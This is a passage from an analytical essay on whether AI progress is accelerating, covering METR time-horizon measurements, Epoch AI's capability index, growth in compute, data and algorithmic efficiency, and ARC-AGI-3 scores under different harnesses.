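The periods overlap, so the longer ones mix slow and fast progress. If a horizon doubled every eight months for four years and then every three months for two years, it would double 14 times in six years, or once every 5.1 months on average, although the horizon never grew at that rate. The shorter periods avoid this problem but contain fewer models, so a single good or bad measurement affects them more.

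The estimated speed-up also depends on the statistical method. When Epoch AI looked for a single break in METR's series, it found one in October 2024 and estimated that progress was only 40% faster afterwards. METR also enlarged its set of tasks for the January figures while keeping the same method, and the doubling times for recent periods became shorter. The March correction of up to 20% matters less here because it amounts to only about a third of one doubling.

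The ECI gives a rough check on these rates. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well, and that the horizon doubles with each gain of about 0.19 units, or 4.5 ECI points. Naam gives a similar figure of about five points for the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon should therefore double about every four months at 14 points a year, and about every nine months at 6 points a year. The four-month figure agrees with METR's estimate for growth since 2023, but METR's estimate for growth since 2024 is clearly faster. Time horizons may have grown especially fast because they mostly measure software work, where recent training has been most effective.

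### When the best models outgrew the suite

The horizons of individual models seem to show the doubling time shrinking repeatedly, which would favour a continuing curve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Between these models, the horizon doubled about every 6.3 months, then every 3.7, then every 3.

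But the last of these figures depends almost entirely on one uncertain measurement. Lee reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the lower limit as 5.3 hours. If that was the true horizon, the doubling time since GPT-5 would be more than seven months, a return to the old pace. A horizon of 66 hours would mean a dramatic acceleration, with a doubling time of about six weeks.

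The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 had completed some of the hardest ones. If, to use invented numbers, the suite had ten 16-hour tasks and nothing longer, then with the slope calculated for Opus 4.5, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete five of them and a model with a 64-hour horizon about seven. Chance alone often changes the result by one or two tasks, so the suite couldn't reliably distinguish models whose horizons differ fourfold. By May 2026, METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

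Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR more often had to guess how long people would need for the very long ones. The 80% horizon is less affected because it falls where the suite has more tasks. Naam puts that horizon at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out after Opus 4.6.

The measurement still changed some forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but even a noisy result can be informative when it comes so early in the forecast year.

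Doubling the time a task takes humans doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, so the scale could also create a false acceleration, but correcting for this would make the speedup look larger. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling adds the same amount, and their estimates predicted the models' successes and failures better than METR's did. They found that doublings added less difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, a range that came before the fastest growth in horizons.

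### METR's new tasks

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's attempt to solve the measurement problem. They tested public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. The new suite includes longer tasks and, according to Newsroom America, more open-ended work. Models were weaker on tasks that call for judgement, such as designing tests, than on coding.

This supports Epoch AI's warning that the speedup may be narrower than the general scores suggest. But a model that is weaker at judgement could still be improving at it just as fast, and only repeated tests on the same tasks would show whether it is. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

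METR can put an upper limit on a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks, and longer tasks produce those failures again. But it is harder to measure how long these tasks take humans, because few people can spend weeks on a task just to provide a comparison. If METR overestimated the length of only the longest tasks by a factor of two, the best models' horizons could look up to twice as long as they are, while older models' horizons would stay the same. If the true doubling time were four months, that error would look like up to four months of additional progress.

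Six weeks earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended that anyone extending a suite to longer tasks publish diagnostic plots with the horizons. Kinniment and colleagues include such diagnostics, along with robustness checks and an account of how METR estimated difficulty. They still warn in their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A break between the old suite and the new one would be weak evidence of acceleration unless the same models showed it on both.

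### How soon a real change would show

Ho and colleagues used simulations to find out how quickly the ECI method would detect a new acceleration. In each simulation, model capability grows steadily and then suddenly grows two, four or eight times as fast, while benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. They generated benchmark scores with random errors from these simulations and gave the method only the scores. The method estimated the models' capabilities, fitted a line with one bend to those of the leading models, and flagged an acceleration if the line was steep enough after the bend compared with before it.

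With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Noise mattered much more, since raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

But the alarm also went off in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the pace really doubled in a given period, and that the method never misses a real doubling. In 100 such periods it would raise 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so about three in five alarms would be false. False alarms are probably this common because the method itself selects the date of the bend, and a few good models in a row are enough to produce a steep final section.

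On real data, the method showed progress speeding up 1.95-fold in April 2024. This was just below the threshold of 2, so the best-documented speedup on record would not have triggered an alarm. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to decide what to examine more closely. A period without alarms is more informative than a single alarm, particularly if it lasts much longer than the two or three months that detection should take.

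### A step or a curve

For the industry as a whole, the ECI has had such a quiet period, rising at a steady rate for two years after September 2024. This favours a step, but the record is still too short to rule out a gentle curve. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the best score rose by 6 points a year in the two years before September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterwards. The curve 2t + 2t², with t in years since September 2022, gives the same total gains of 12 points after two years and 40 after four, although its rate goes up by 4 points a year every year.

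| Date | Points gained with a step | Points gained on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 6 | 4 |
| September 2024 | 12 | 12 |
| September 2025 | 26 | 24 |
| September 2026 | 40 | 40 |
| September 2027 | 54 | 60 |

Up to September 2026, the two never differ by more than 2 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. GPT-5.2, for example, has an ECI of 152, with an interval from 149 to 157. A trend based on many models is more precise, but a difference this small is still hard to detect.

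One recent figure fits the curve slightly better than the step. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI. The curve gives about 16 points a year for that period, and the step gives 14. But over little more than a year, the difference between 14 and 16.4 adds up to only about 3 points, and OpenAI's version of the index may not match Epoch AI's exactly.

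A much larger change would be easy to see. If the whole industry had doubled its pace in October 2025, the best score a year later would have been about 14 points above the old trend, and Epoch AI's straight line would no longer fit. The roughly twofold speedup that METR found at Anthropic has therefore not doubled the pace of the public frontier. This may be partly because Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, as Naam argues, and thezvi points out that the speedup is clearest in models the company hasn't released.

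A step in 2024 followed by steady, fast progress therefore best describes the public frontier, at least in mathematics, programming and other work whose answers software can check. If the gentle curve is right instead, the best ECI score should be about 6 points above the straight line by September 2027.

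## Whether computing power, data and algorithms can keep up

The best ECI score has risen by about the same number of points each year since 2024, but developers have had to multiply their inputs every year to achieve this. Even to maintain that pace, they have to keep increasing computing power exponentially or save an equivalent amount of it through better data and methods. For progress to accelerate, at least one of these inputs would have to grow faster than it does now.

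### Training compute and the supply of chips

Training compute for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI. Training costs grew more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year, because chips improved. Since 2023, each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year. Higher spending and cheaper computing together explain the growth in compute (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2), with spending accounting for almost four fifths of it on a logarithmic scale.

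Spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, according to Henshall. If the cost of a leading model rose 3.5-fold every year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would pass $600 billion in early 2030. The starting figure is rough, but even a tenth of that total would be a lot of money for one model. Epoch AI nevertheless expects present trends to continue through 2030.

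Chip supply is a tighter limit. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, the computing power of all the world's AI chips will soon grow about 2.5-fold a year too, while training compute grows about 5-fold. The largest training run's share of the world's chips would then double every year. If that share were 2% today, it would reach 64% in five years, and in six the largest run would need more chips than exist.

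Developers can keep training compute growing faster than chip supply for a while by training for longer or by moving chips from other work. In one calculation, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that training takes a tenth of the compute OpenAI spends on research and development. Moving the rest into training would allow a single tenfold increase, enough to outgrow chip supply for a little over three years, but would leave no compute for experiments.

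Growth in computing power has slowed before. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computing power used to train notable language models had grown 9.5-fold a year since 2017. Growth among the largest language models slowed to about 5-fold a year around 2020, when they caught up with the largest AI models of other kinds. Growth among the largest AI models overall had already slowed around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments used only a small part of the computing power already available, so they could expand quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

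The biggest construction projects also point to slower growth. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, an increase of about 2.5 times in 14 months. A developer can link several sites for one training run, but the largest site is growing at roughly the pace of chip sales, well below 5-fold a year.

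Growth in training compute may already have started to slow. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that AI capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. One weak year is compatible with average growth of 5-fold a year since 2020. If the essay is right, other inputs made up the difference.

### What a slowdown in compute would do

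Whitfill and colleagues built a model to estimate how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizons. They assume that the time horizon Y depends only on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A · C)

Algorithms improve according to the growth law for research described earlier, except that the only research input is E, the compute used for experiments. If E grows at a constant rate, A soon settles at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total compute, then

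growth of Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

Here ε measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when the algorithms stay the same. Since ε and λ/β are constants, halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon. Halving 5-fold annual growth in this sense gives √5, or about 2.2-fold, which is slightly below the current growth rate of chip sales.

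Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45. At that value, doubling training compute makes the horizon 37% longer, and doubling the horizon through compute alone takes 4.6 times as much compute. They based this estimate on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers trained models of different sizes with the same methods. On logarithmic axes, the points lay close to parallel straight lines over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although they levelled off somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this evidence decisive, since it comes from only two families.

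The model assumes there is no research feedback loop. Its research equation has no term for researchers, human or artificial, so adding AI scientists without adding chips would not speed up progress in the model. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff to the equation, halving compute growth cut the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Their result would change much more if the same number of chips could run more AI scientists and this sped up progress.

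OpenAI's forecast of its computing budget, as the press reported it in September 2025, has compute growing at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under that forecast, the model predicts a time horizon of one working month at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. For example, if the doubling time rose from 7 months to 14, a milestone two doublings past the slowdown would arrive 14 months late, and one six doublings past it 42 months late.

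These dates are probably too late, because Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the horizon would keep doubling every seven months, and recent models have improved faster than that. If the horizon doubled every four months from GPT-5's 138 minutes in August 2025, it would reach one working month in about September 2027, before the expected slowdown begins.

The faster pace since 2024 is also a problem for the model. Horizons started to grow faster while annual growth in chip sales fell from 6-fold to 2.5-fold, and Epoch AI reports no matching jump in training compute. If horizon growth depended only on compute growth, it shouldn't have sped up. Something outside the two equations must have contributed, most likely the new training methods behind reasoning models. The model is still a reasonable guide to how a slowdown in compute growth would affect horizons if nothing else changed.

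### Whether the text ran out

Training data has to grow along with compute. Under the scaling rule that replaced earlier ones in 2022, developers with more compute should increase model size and the amount of text in equal proportion. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of text, so 5 times as much compute calls for about 2.2 times as much text. The amount people write doesn't grow that much every year, which helps explain why Epoch researchers expected high-quality text to run out by 2026. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought in 2023 that there was still plenty left.

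The data shortage seems to have arrived gradually. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limited data already reduces the gains from larger pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also argues that AI would have improved faster in 2025 with more good text from the internet, but that reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. This is an informed opinion, since nobody can observe how AI would have progressed with more text. It matches Sevilla's 2023 prediction that developers would find ways around the problem.

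Developers found better text as well as more of it. To test how much the better text helped, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. Compared with the 2019 versions, better text reduced the compute needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks 12-fold, while better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

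The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models process, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. For the 2025 collection, its makers searched a copy of much of the internet and used software to predict which pages would improve a model. Progress from better selection will eventually end, since most of the collections draw on the same stock of web pages. Better selection may also matter less for the largest models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. If a developer filters too strictly, a large model has to train on the same pages dozens of times, which works less well than training on more pages of lower average quality.

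AI models can also write training text for other models. This works very well when a small model imitates a larger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of a language model called BERT with 3% of the training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so imitation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without necessarily extending them. According to Forethought, models trained only on AI-written text often do worse than models whose data includes some human writing. Patel and Han didn't test AI-written text, and they consider its value a crucial open question.

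### Paying for practice

Since the first reasoning models came out, developers have also bought practice environments, in which a model attempts a task, such as rebuilding an existing piece of software, and a program checks the result and rewards success. The supply of these environments depends on money and expertise rather than on how much people have already written. The data company Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples for its AI to learn from.

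Forethought expects data to become harder to improve once AI passes the best human experts. Until then, developers can copy skills from people or finished products. After that, AI will have to produce better examples than any it has seen, for instance by thinking about each one for much longer. Forethought expects this to cause a one-time slowdown, after which progress could speed up again, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer are usually easier than solving it. It adds that data in many fields is already close to expert level, so if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the slowdown may be small.

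Some data shortages are limited to particular subjects. Forethought points out that developers have plenty of data about writing code but little that shows how good researchers choose what to work on. The forum post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* predicts a broader shortage between 2028 and 2031, around the time the chip industry will have to build new factories. It therefore predicts slower progress than most people expect.

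Toby Ord raises a different concern, that reinforcement learning gives a model little information for the compute it uses. When a model learns to predict text, it receives a correction at every token. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, it receives only one signal, success or failure, at the end of an attempt. That signal contains at most one bit of information, even if the attempt was 10,000 tokens long. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the signal contains 0.08 bits on average. An attempt ten times as long uses at least ten times as much compute and still yields no more than one bit, so training should become less efficient as developers move to longer tasks.

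Ord is right about the number of bits, but some bits are much more useful than others. Many of the corrections in text prediction concern the choice of one word over another, while a passed test shows that a whole chain of reasoning worked. A model trained on most of the internet may already have the skills it needs and require only a little information to start using them. An estimate cited by Epoch AI supports this view. It puts early reasoning models' improvement on science and mathematics benchmarks at about what a tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved.

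Developers can also get more information from each attempt by scoring each step, although someone has to design the scoring. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to expect each further gain from reinforcement learning to take more computing power, especially on long tasks. It doesn't show that the gains will stop, and growth in the ECI has not slowed so far.

### How fast algorithms improve

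Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency in two main ways. The simpler is to choose a level of performance, find the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. The other is to fit a statistical model to many AI models, which separates the effect of compute from everything else that improved over time. Either way, "algorithmic" progress usually includes better data, because the estimate includes every gain that compute doesn't explain.

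Three estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result agree well, but a wider set of estimates shows much less agreement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from 2026, compares the three, in which the compute needed halves every 8, 6 or 7½ months. These rates correspond to roughly 3- to 4-fold reductions a year.

| Source | Yearly saving in compute | Range | What it measures |
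|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6-fold | 1.5–1.65 | small models on easy questions, 2019–2025 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5–64 | pre-training only, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2–37 | reaching a given time horizon |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 1–50 | reaching a given general score |
| Scher (2025) | 16- to 60-fold | 2–200 | catching up with an earlier model, 2023–2025 |

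The ranges come from different methods, so they aren't directly comparable. The range for the 3-fold estimate is also much wider than in the original paper, because the same team recalculated it with newer data.

To get the 6-fold figure, Ho and colleagues first measured how much compute alone improves a model. Within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by one. They then looked at leading models from different dates and found that capability at a fixed level of compute had risen by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

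The result depends heavily on the estimate of how much compute helps. The lower that estimate, the more of the progress the calculation attributes to better algorithms. Using Llama 3.1 alone gives an estimate of 0.12 units and a yearly saving of about 20-fold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest figure, but unlike the others, it estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached falls. Later developers have an advantage because they can train on text that the first model wrote and know in advance that the level is reachable. For each of 12 levels on a general index, Scher found the models that had reached it with the least compute and measured the trend. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median and nearly 60-fold a year on a weighted average.

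The trends for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and some were based on only two models. A commenter objected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama model had inflated the results because their developers had made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. Scher removed both, which lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks in the index, and many do more reasoning before answering, which uses compute that isn't counted as training compute. Even so, the commenter forecast a 13-fold saving for one level over the year to September 2026, while Scher's overall guess was 20-fold.

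The estimates in the table tend to rise with the dates they cover, but the later studies also include more kinds of improvement, and Scher's estimate is for followers instead of leaders. Nobody has applied one method to the whole period and found a clear speedup in algorithmic progress. In its newsletter, Epoch AI gives a best guess of about 10-fold improvement a year, including the later stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

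### Gains that need a larger scale

The usual estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced components of a small modern model with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same result. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with nearly 22 if their separate effects had multiplied. Including improvements taken from other research, the total was still below 100-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a total of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023, at 3-fold a year.

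Most of the difference seems to come from two changes whose benefits increase with scale. The larger was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. If that trend continues up to the amounts of compute developers used in 2023, the switch accounts for a 352-fold reduction in compute. The other change, the new scaling rule for model size and text, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a reduction of about 3,400-fold.

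On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of new ideas came from the growing benefit of two old ones. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. As developers train it with more compute every year, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

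The experiments were very small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the calculation for 2023 extends the measured trend across about five orders of magnitude of compute, so a slightly different slope would change the result a lot. The theory also can't explain why AI kept improving in a year when training compute hardly grew. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely reason.

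Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula to show what dependence on scale would mean in an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) · T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A again to 200 doesn't increase capability until the developer has more compute. In that case, a sudden increase in ideas from AI researchers would have little effect without new chips.

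But they also suggest that the causation may be reversed, with researchers finding algorithms that suit large models because they expected to train large models. If chips had been scarce, researchers might have looked for, and found, methods that save compute at a fixed scale. We can't tell from the past how many such methods exist, because training compute grew throughout the period. Forethought thinks algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, the number that determines whether a research feedback loop can sustain itself.

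### More computing for each answer

Training uses compute once for each model, but a developer can also use more compute every time the model answers, as with reasoning models. This second use of compute grew very quickly because it started from almost nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's short answer costs one cent to produce and an expert would charge $50 for the same work. If the developer lets the model think a thousand times as long, the answer costs $10, which is still less than the expert charges. Another thousandfold increase would raise the cost to $10,000, and customers would hire the expert. The first increase can happen within a year or two. After that, thinking time can grow only as computing gets cheaper or as models take on more valuable work.

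The total supply of chips sets another limit. Giving every user ten times as much thinking takes ten times as many chips, and chips that are answering questions can't train the next model at the same time. Chip sales, which grow 2.5-fold a year, have to cover both uses and any growth in the number of users. But customers pay for answers, and that money can help finance more chips.

Longer thinking also makes the other inputs harder to measure. If a model reaches an old score with a tenth of the training compute but thinks for a hundred times as long, an estimate of algorithmic efficiency will show a tenfold saving, even though using the model may take more compute overall. Some of the apparent efficiency gain since 2024 therefore comes from shifting compute from training to answering.

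### Where an acceleration could come from

The estimates by Ho and colleagues can be used to split the annual rise in the ECI between compute and algorithms. If one unit of capability equals about 24 ECI points, a 5-fold annual increase in training compute adds between 6 and 7 points a year, and better algorithms and data add about 7, for a total close to the observed 14. This agreement isn't independent evidence, because the contribution from algorithms and data is defined as the growth that compute doesn't explain. But the split makes it possible to estimate how slower compute growth would affect the ECI's rise.

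| Growth of training compute | ECI points a year if algorithms improve regardless | ECI points a year if algorithms depend on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 14 | 14 |
| 2.5-fold, as for chip sales | 11 | 8 |
| none | 7 | 0 |

The right-hand column applies the proportional rule from Whitfill and colleagues to the ECI. If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales do now, progress would slow by a fifth to almost a half. In the worse case, time horizons that now double every four months would double about every seven months. All of these figures are rough; for example, Ho and colleagues' range for progress at fixed compute is about 2 to 12 points a year.

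Computing power can support fast progress for a few more years, but not acceleration. Chip sales would have to grow at least twice as fast as they do now just to keep up with the past trend in training compute. Developers can replace scarce text with practice environments for as long as they can afford them, so data can probably help maintain the pace, but at a rising cost. Letting AI think for longer has already given it a large boost, which developers can't repeat at the same price.

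That leaves algorithms and better-designed data as the only inputs that could make progress accelerate for long, and only if most of their gains don't depend on larger training runs. If compute keeps growing 5-fold a year, raising the pace from 14 to 21 ECI points a year would require the yearly compute savings from better methods to rise from 6-fold to 36-fold. Epoch AI's interval for the present rate of savings includes both 6-fold and 36-fold, so existing estimates of algorithmic efficiency are too imprecise to detect such a change. It would show up first in the ECI.

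## How much experience AI needs to learn something new

Better methods have mostly reduced the computing power AI needs to reach a given level of skill, rather than the amount of experience it needs. Developers can buy more chips, but they can't easily give AI more practice at many professional skills. AI can match experts in those skills quickly only if it can learn them from little experience.

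### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A high test score doesn't show how much practice it took. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. The definition accounts for the system's priors (what it knew or had built in beforehand), its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from anything it has met.

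Suppose two programs reach the same chess rating, one after a thousand practice games and the other after ten million. Watching them play wouldn't reveal that the first learned far more from each game. The comparison is fair only if neither program started with a library of master games.

Chollet controls for priors and experience because a developer with unlimited amounts of either can build a highly skilled system that hardly generalises. In the extreme case, a program that has stored the answer to every question in a fixed test gets full marks without learning anything.

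Chollet doesn't claim that his definition of intelligence is the only valid one. AI can match a human skill without being intelligent by his definition, because learning inefficiently is a disadvantage only where practice is scarce. A Go program, for example, can play millions of games against itself, so it can overtake the best players even if it learns little from each game.

### Words and hours of play

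Language is the usual example of how much data AI needs to learn. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues note in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that children acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly 11 trillion words at about three quarters of a word per token. That is more than 100,000 times as many words as children need.

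This ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because the child and the model don't learn the same things. Llama 3 also learned programming, law and several languages, which no child learns from 100 million words. Children also learn from more than words, because they see what people are talking about, act on it and get a response. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old had taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had received as text. Much of that visual data is repetitive, so the figure isn't a fair measure of experience either. Children also inherit a brain shaped by evolution, and nobody knows how many words of training that is equivalent to.

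The BabyLM competition makes the comparison fairer by limiting language models to at most 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a stricter category. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning models of 2023 outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. The competition mainly tests grammar and basic language understanding, so models can apparently learn much of that from about as many words as a child encounters, though they need far more text to learn about the world.

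Developers can also get more out of a fixed amount of text by using more computing power. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens. Larger models and more repetition of the text eventually lead to memorisation, so they applied a penalty on large internal numbers, about 30 times as strong as usual, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that with unlimited compute, this combination would match the accuracy of their standard recipe with about a fifth of the data. A fivefold saving is useful when text is scarce, but it is small compared with a 100,000-fold gap.

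Video games allow a closer match, since people and programs can play the same game for the same time. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN learned Atari games from the screen image alone, but it had about 38 days' worth of play for each game. Researchers later limited programs to 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learns to predict how a game will respond and uses those predictions to plan. After two hours, its median score over 26 games was 109%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester who had also practised for about two hours. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) reached human level under the same limit without planning, using a larger network that learned from each observation many more times.

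In about six years, the amount of play AI needed to reach roughly human level fell about 500-fold. This is one of the clearest cases of AI literally learning faster. But the researchers developed their methods on the same well-known games. Each system also learned one game from scratch and couldn't play any other, whereas a person starting a new game already knows that objects fall, keys open doors and enemies are best avoided.

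### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure how quickly a system learns a game it has never seen. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player must work them out by experimenting. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Official scores come from games that the foundation keeps private.

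The score depends on the number of actions. If people need h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, then

level score = (h/a)²

with a small allowance for beating people. An AI that takes 100 actions where people take 10 therefore gets 1% for that level. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. Later levels count for more: in a game with five scored levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

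A model that finished only the first level of every game, as efficiently as people, would score 6.7%. The best model when the benchmark came out in March 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% according to the paper's April revision. Leading models were failing even the introductory levels, or finishing them far less efficiently than people.

The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person may not solve every one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level. The value of h is a median among those who completed the level, so AI is compared only with people who succeeded.

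Six months later the best scores looked completely different.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The Opus 5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and both Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the program that connects a model to the game. The two columns differ in how much the model remembers between moves.

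### Why Astra has two scores

With the standard harness, a model loses its hidden reasoning after each move and carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. With the second harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra keeps that reasoning and condenses long conversations instead of losing their content. OpenAI had argued for these features in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game with the features switched on. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly.

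Memory made more difference to Astra than extra thinking did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter, 34 points more than with maximum effort on the standard harness. At that setting there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the handling of long conversations may account for much of the gap, though ARC Prize's figures don't separate the effects of the two features. The adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000, probably because the model didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly.

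The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with earlier models, since scores rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months under roughly the same conditions. TNW says many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different tests. A model could get 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people, or by failing many of the harder levels. The second is more likely, since ARC Prize observed that once leading models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people.

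The 99.9% is more informative about how much experience AI needs. A person playing one of these games remembers the previous moves without writing them down, and the adapter gives Astra something similar. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected that people and AI would still differ in the number of actions they used, even on games that AI could solve.

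Astra needed less experience, but it cost more per game than a human tester. The 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

The low scores in March also had causes other than slow learning. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text-based discovery games, includes an experiment with five ARC-AGI-3 games rewritten as short strings of characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the private games, cleared every level of all five. The rewritten games weren't exact copies and came from the easier public set, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty was in seeing and spatial reasoning. ARC Prize disagrees, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97% on a version of one game when researchers gave it a handcrafted strategy and left the grid's presentation unchanged. That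 shows the model could read the grid well enough once it knew what to look for, but the grid may still have made it harder for a model to discover the rules by itself.

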